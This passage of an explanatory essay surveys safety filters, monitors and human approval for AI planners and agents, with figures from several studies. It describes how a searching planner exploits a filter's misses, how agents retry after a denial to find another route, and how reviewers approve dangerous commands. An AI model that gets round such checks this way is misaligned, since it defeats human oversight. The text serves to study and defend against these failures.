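How much a latent state forces a filter to refuse can be measured from recorded data. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian sort recorded actions into cells, so that each cell contains similar latent states and similar actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose there are 100 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones in four cells:

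| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid all ten unsafe actions only by refusing cells 2, 3 and 4. It must therefore refuse at least 60 of the 100 safe actions, and refusing exactly those cells achieves this minimum. In general, if cell j contains a_j safe actions and b_j unsafe ones, the minimum share is

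overlap = (sum of a_j over cells where b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells)

The bound holds only if the filter must catch every recorded hazard. If one miss were acceptable, the filter could allow cell 3 and refuse 40 safe actions instead of 60. The overlap also depends on cell size and would fall to zero if the cells were small enough to hold one action each, so it is most useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

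Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal. Each run had a block in a random place, which was visible in the camera images but missing from the data on the ball's position and speed. An action was unsafe if it led the ball to touch a wall or the block before the ball could brake to a stop. In the first design, a classifier used the latent state of a world model that had learned without safety labels. In the second, the world model learned to predict the safety labels alongside its usual objective. The third left the world model unchanged and added a separate encoder that learned only from the safety labels.

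They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter separated a pair if it rejected the action in the scene where it was unsafe and accepted it in the other.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs separated | Block hazards accepted |
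|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0.302 | 0.00 | 0.153 |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 0.318 | 0.10 | 0.116 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.161 | 0.86 | 0.029 |

The latent state of the world model trained without safety labels held almost no information about the block. Moving the block changed that state by about 0.001% of the typical distance between different hazard scenes. The model's training had included the repair from Toso, LeCun and colleagues, but the ball's ordinary movements reveal what the robot did whether or not the encoder records the block. Adding safety labels to the world model raised the relative distance to about 1%, so the block was recorded, but only weakly. With the separate encoder, the relative distance was 88%.

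The last column shows why an overall error rate can be misleading. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but the filter on the world model without labels accepted 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. It could still meet the overall target by rejecting actions that led to collisions with walls, which it could predict from the ball's position. A calibrated novelty score could likewise perform well on average while missing a class of dangers that depend on information its encoder drops.

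The separate encoder also interfered least with the task. When a goal was reachable, the planner reached it in 72% of runs with this filter, the same as with no filter, compared with 39% and 32% with the other two filters. Runs ending in a collision with the block fell from 11% without a filter to 1% with the separate encoder, but wall collisions were more common with this filter (6%) than with the others (1% or less).

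These results come from one maze and one world model. The size of the advantage also depends on the classifier. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the exact position of the block, it rejected 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The encoder therefore helped partly by putting the information in a form the classifier could easily use.

### Whether someone has to name the hazards

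The separate encoder kept information about the block because the labels marked touching it as unsafe. If the maze had also contained a puddle that slowly ruined the ball, and nobody had labelled that as damage, training would not have pushed the encoder to record the puddle. The encoder might even be worse than the original world model for detecting unknown dangers, because it compresses each pair of camera images to 16 numbers that only need to predict labelled hazards.

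Conservatism was meant to spare people from listing every poison. If the latent state records only features that predict labelled harms, people still need that list to train the encoder, so the repair is circular as a basis for conservatism. The information test from Kim and colleagues has the same limitation because it requires labels for safe and unsafe situations.

The objection is weaker if labels record results instead of naming the causes of harm. The label "somebody fell ill after dinner" covers every poison that has made somebody ill, and the encoder can learn whatever features of the images predict it. But this requires records of people falling ill, preferably many, and some visible trace of the cause. It offers no protection against kinds of disaster that have never happened, which is where novelty was supposed to be most useful.

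Another reply is to add more sensors. A thermal camera bought to stop wax from overheating would also show a burner left on, so a general-purpose sensor can reveal dangers its buyers never considered. But someone still has to choose the sensors, and those chosen will miss some dangers. An odour sensor would detect some spoiled food but not botulinum toxin, which has no smell. The encoder can also drop a new sensor's readings, just as it dropped the block, unless training requires it to keep them.

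Designers can also make the model predict a wider range of things, such as every sensor reading, the weight and temperature of objects, and what people do afterwards. The results from Grimm and colleagues and from Vakalis suggest that more varied targets force a model to keep more information in its latent state. This improves on naming hazards, because a designer can have the model predict temperatures without having thought of each way heat can do harm. It also reduces the dependence on the proxy. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) note in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that latent states tied to one task are hard to reuse for another. A household's unstated wishes are in effect another task.

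However, a broader latent state can make each feature count for less. If the latent state in the earlier example had 1,000 numbers instead of 192, the bulging lid would still add 16 to the total, but the totals for ordinary dinners would vary by about 45. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary dinners would then flag the bulge only about 10% of the time.

Checking each number separately works better. If the 1,000 checks together are to flag 5% of ordinary dinners, each can raise a false alarm only about once in 20,000 dinners, which puts its threshold at roughly 4 standard deviations. The bulge would then set off an alarm about half the time. This works because the bulge happens to affect a single number. If its effect were spread thinly over many, separate checks could miss it, and a designer would have to know which combination to watch.

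## Searching for plans under a novelty limit, and referring unusual ones to people

A check that stops 98% of unsafe plans sounds strict, but a planner may consider hundreds of plans before it acts. The planner that Mootz and colleagues used in their maze samples 300 candidates, chooses among them, and sends only its choice to the safety filter. Suppose a planner instead ran all 300 through the filter and kept whatever passed. If all 300 were unsafe and each had an independent 2% chance of passing, about six would pass on average (300 × 0.02). The chance that at least one passed would be

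1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this selection inflation. It requires only varied candidates and permission to retry after a rejection, so it can happen without hostile intent.

The example assumes that all 300 candidates are unsafe. If only 30 were, an average of 0.6 unsafe plans would pass the filter, and the chance that at least one passed would be 45%. The chance that the planner picks an unsafe plan also depends on how it ranks the plans that pass. Suppose 190 of the 270 safe plans pass too. If the ranking has nothing to do with safety, the planner picks an unsafe plan about 0.3% of the time. If unsafe plans are always the cheapest and the planner ranks by price, it picks one 45% of the time. This second case resembles model exploitation, except that the planner exploits the filter's errors instead of the world model's.

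Correlation between candidates leaves the average number of unsafe plans that pass at six, but lowers the chance that any pass. If the 300 unsafe plans were near-copies of each other, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance that any passed would be only 2%. With ten groups of 30 near-copies, it would be 18%. Making the candidates more varied, which usually helps a planner find better plans, raises the chance back towards 99.8%.

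Another problem is that different checks may miss the same unsafe plans. If two checks each pass 2% of unsafe plans, together they pass 0.04% when their errors are independent, but 2% when both miss the same plans. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of the errors that a particular language model tends to make, so it recommends measuring the checker on that model's own errors.

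A designer can compensate for checking many candidates by setting a stricter limit on each one. As *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, if each check's error rate holds whatever happened before it, the designer can add the rates to bound the total chance of an error without assuming independence. To keep that total to at most 1% for 300 unsafe candidates, each could have at most a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing. Conformal calibration at that level needs at least 29,999 recorded unsafe actions, and Mootz and colleagues used 598. A stricter limit also makes a filter refuse more safe actions. When they tightened the limit from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused by the filter on the ordinary world model rose from 30% to 67%.

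Sometimes it is better to search less. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. The tests miss some bugs, and when they counted the harm from faulty programs that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Calibration on logged actions

Conformal calibration's guarantee also may not hold for actions chosen by a planner. It requires new unsafe actions to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, whereas a planner picks actions that score well. They leave extending the guarantee to a planner's proposals for future work.

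The results for their filter on the ordinary world model suggest how the guarantee could fail. The filter missed about 2% of unsafe actions overall but 15% of those involving the block, so the block can have accounted for at most about 12% of the unsafe random actions. A planner that was good at avoiding walls might make most of its mistakes near the block, and the filter would then miss closer to 15% of them.

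*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes the same problem in molecular design. Researchers fit a model to data on known molecules and use it to design new ones, so the new molecules depend on the data meant for calibrating predictions about them.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a partial solution. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose rate of violations is already acceptable, and an optimised policy π. The system then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

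min(π(a), β · π₀(a))

In the quantilization example, the cook used meat left out overnight in 0.1% of dinners, a new supplier in 3.9% and the usual ingredients in 96%. Suppose an optimised policy would choose these options 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. With β = 2, the system uses the meat left out overnight only 1.1% of the time.

The cap resembles a quantilizer's limit, but here the data determine its size. The method raises β in steps and reweights the recorded violations according to how often the new policy would take each action. It stops before the estimated violation rate, plus a safety margin, exceeds the user's chosen level. In a simulated test of designing biological sequences, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without the cap, while the capped policies kept that share under control. But the guarantee holds only on average across situations, and it assumes the mix of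 situations stays the same. It also covers only violations that someone can label, so it wouldn't help on the day the household's tins spoil.

### The dangerous member of a familiar set

Better calibration doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry, in Arbital's entry on conservative concepts, that a strong search could find a dangerous plan among the familiar ones. Ordinary behaviour would rarely produce such a plan, but a strong optimiser searches the accepted set for whatever is most extreme by some criterion.

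Suppose the kitchen records include one dinner with four-day-old meat, another with a very short cooking time and a third with a low oven temperature, all of which turned out fine. A robot that minimises cost might combine all three. Each choice is within the recorded range, but the result is old, undercooked meat. This plan would exceed the novelty limit if the score covered combinations, but the robot would then choose the cheapest plan within the limit.

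Yudkowsky suggests a definition of conservatism that would exclude such plans automatically. A plan would be exceptional, and so not conservative, if it were the only otherwise conservative plan with some special property that the optimiser was selecting for. For example, if a robot is trying to maximise the number of burritos a household orders, and just one of 10,000 familiar recipes would make people order burritos every night, that recipe is exceptional even if its ingredients are ordinary.

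Yudkowsky notes the difficulty that any planned event is special because the AI planned it. Similarly, only the cheapest plan has the property of being cheapest. If the rule excludes it for that reason, the next plan becomes the cheapest and the rule excludes that one too, until none are left. The rule needs a way to ignore properties that any chosen plan would have, and Yudkowsky doesn't provide one.

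A looser rule might accept a plan only if, say, 100 other familiar plans score nearly as well. This rule, which is similar to quantilization, would exclude the freak recipe and allow an ordinary cheap dinner. But it would also reject a real improvement that only one plan offers, and it would fail if all 100 plans shared a flaw, such as using the same spoiled tin.

### Asking a person about unusual steps

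Yudkowsky also suggests that the system could report unusual steps instead of avoiding them. This makes sense when the unusual option is better in other ways, for example if synthesising a burrito would have fewer side effects than any familiar method. It works well for plan C, because the household can easily decide whether to try a new supplier. Plan D is harder to decide on, since few households could judge the machine's waste. For plan B, the robot has nothing unusual to report.

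Arbital says only that flagging would have "the standard problems with user checking". Studies of coding agents have since measured some of these problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the agent asked for approval to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic reported the results while explaining why it had made the classifier the default.

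In normal use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan, which also reduces the number of questions.

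People also need to know what a step will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of coding agents and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

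False alarms encourage people to approve everything. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a novelty check flags every dangerous plan and 5% of the others. About 50 of every 51 flags are then false alarms, so a household that approves every flagged plan will be right about 98% of the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in its classifier. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 850. A slower second stage rechecked those and cut the share flagged to 0.4%, or about 40. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 such actions.

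*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to search for another route when a user denies a request. In Anthropic's system, the agent can try again after a block, but a person takes over after three blocks in a row. If every attempt were unsafe and had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer route, so the real risk should be much lower.

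### Steps that look ordinary one by one

Human reviewers can also miss a danger that comes from combining ordinary steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal.

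They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

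Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. For dangers that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Half of the requests were unsafe, so people in ordinary use, who see far fewer unsafe requests, may be less alert.

The software behind the consequence summaries tracks which files came from which. Used as an automatic check, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its record of those steps. But it caught only 30 when it couldn't compare actions with the user's stated restrictions, which limits its use for protecting wishes that nobody has stated.

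### Predicting effects before an agent acts

Some language-model agents now use a world model to check their actions before carrying them out. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to agents that operate a computer. A second language model predicts the immediate effect of each proposed action and any problems it might cause later. For example, upgrading a computer's main copy of Python might get one project running but break other software that needs the old version. The second model compares both predictions with written rules, and if it predicts a violation, the agent has to revise its plan and propose a different action.

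On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 87% to 99% and the share that completed the task from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests agents against malicious instructions on websites, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The safety gain was smaller on tasks with delayed risks, where prediction should matter most. Agents already followed the rules in 93.2% of those runs without a check. SafePred raised this to 100%, but so did a simple safety prompt. SafePred's main advantage was that agents completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, compared with 2% with the prompt.

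In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions themselves cause the improvement, using four models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with a mandatory check that could block actions.

| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
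|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four models safer on the digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. The check also made the models process 6.3 times as much text on the digital tasks. When agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, the safety score on digital tasks fell for two of the four models.

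Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions for Qwen with useless ones. Irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverted predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break rules, so a high safety score doesn't show that the predictions were useful.

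Accurate predictions of single steps didn't help much either. When the check used each action's real result, obtained by trying it in a separate copy of the environment, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. In tests on recorded runs, several prediction models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the first step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were safe.

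### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging an action by its probability of harm instead of its novelty. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most pessimistic member puts the probability of harm below 1%, the true probability must also be below 1%.

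Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the method considers only the more probable theories. It keeps each one whose probability given the evidence is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. Let w be the probability that the system initially gives to the true theory. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

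Suppose the kitchen robot has three theories about plan D's machine:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is safe | 90% | 0.1% |
| It sometimes leaks | 8% | 1% |
| Its waste is toxic | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is about 1.4%, so a robot that accepts risks of up to 5% would use the machine. With α = 0.01, the set includes the third theory, so the bound is 60% and the robot refuses. With α = 0.05, the set excludes the third theory and the bound falls to 1%.

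This could judge some plans better than a novelty score would. The robot could order from a new supplier if every plausible theory predicted safe food, and it would reject meat left out overnight even though the cook has used it. The bound also holds for all actions and all times at once, so a planner could test 300 plans or 300 million without increasing δ. A filter that passes 2% of unsafe plans, by contrast, becomes more likely to let one through as the planner tests more. Small risks can still add up. With a 10% risk of harm at each of 25 steps, the total risk is 93%.

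In an experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The method rejected almost every action when α was close to 0. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as simply averaging over the theories.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered, and the system needs data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. Calculating the bound exactly is intractable for realistic problems, so they expect to estimate it with a neural network. They ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An approximate bound may not hold for every plan. If the network badly underestimated the risk of one dangerous plan in 100,000, a planner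 that tried a million dangerous plans would find about ten such errors.

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that more computing power could make these estimates approach the exact values, which might improve safety. But a planner could use the same computing power to search more plans, so safety would improve only if the estimator's errors became rarer faster than the search expanded.
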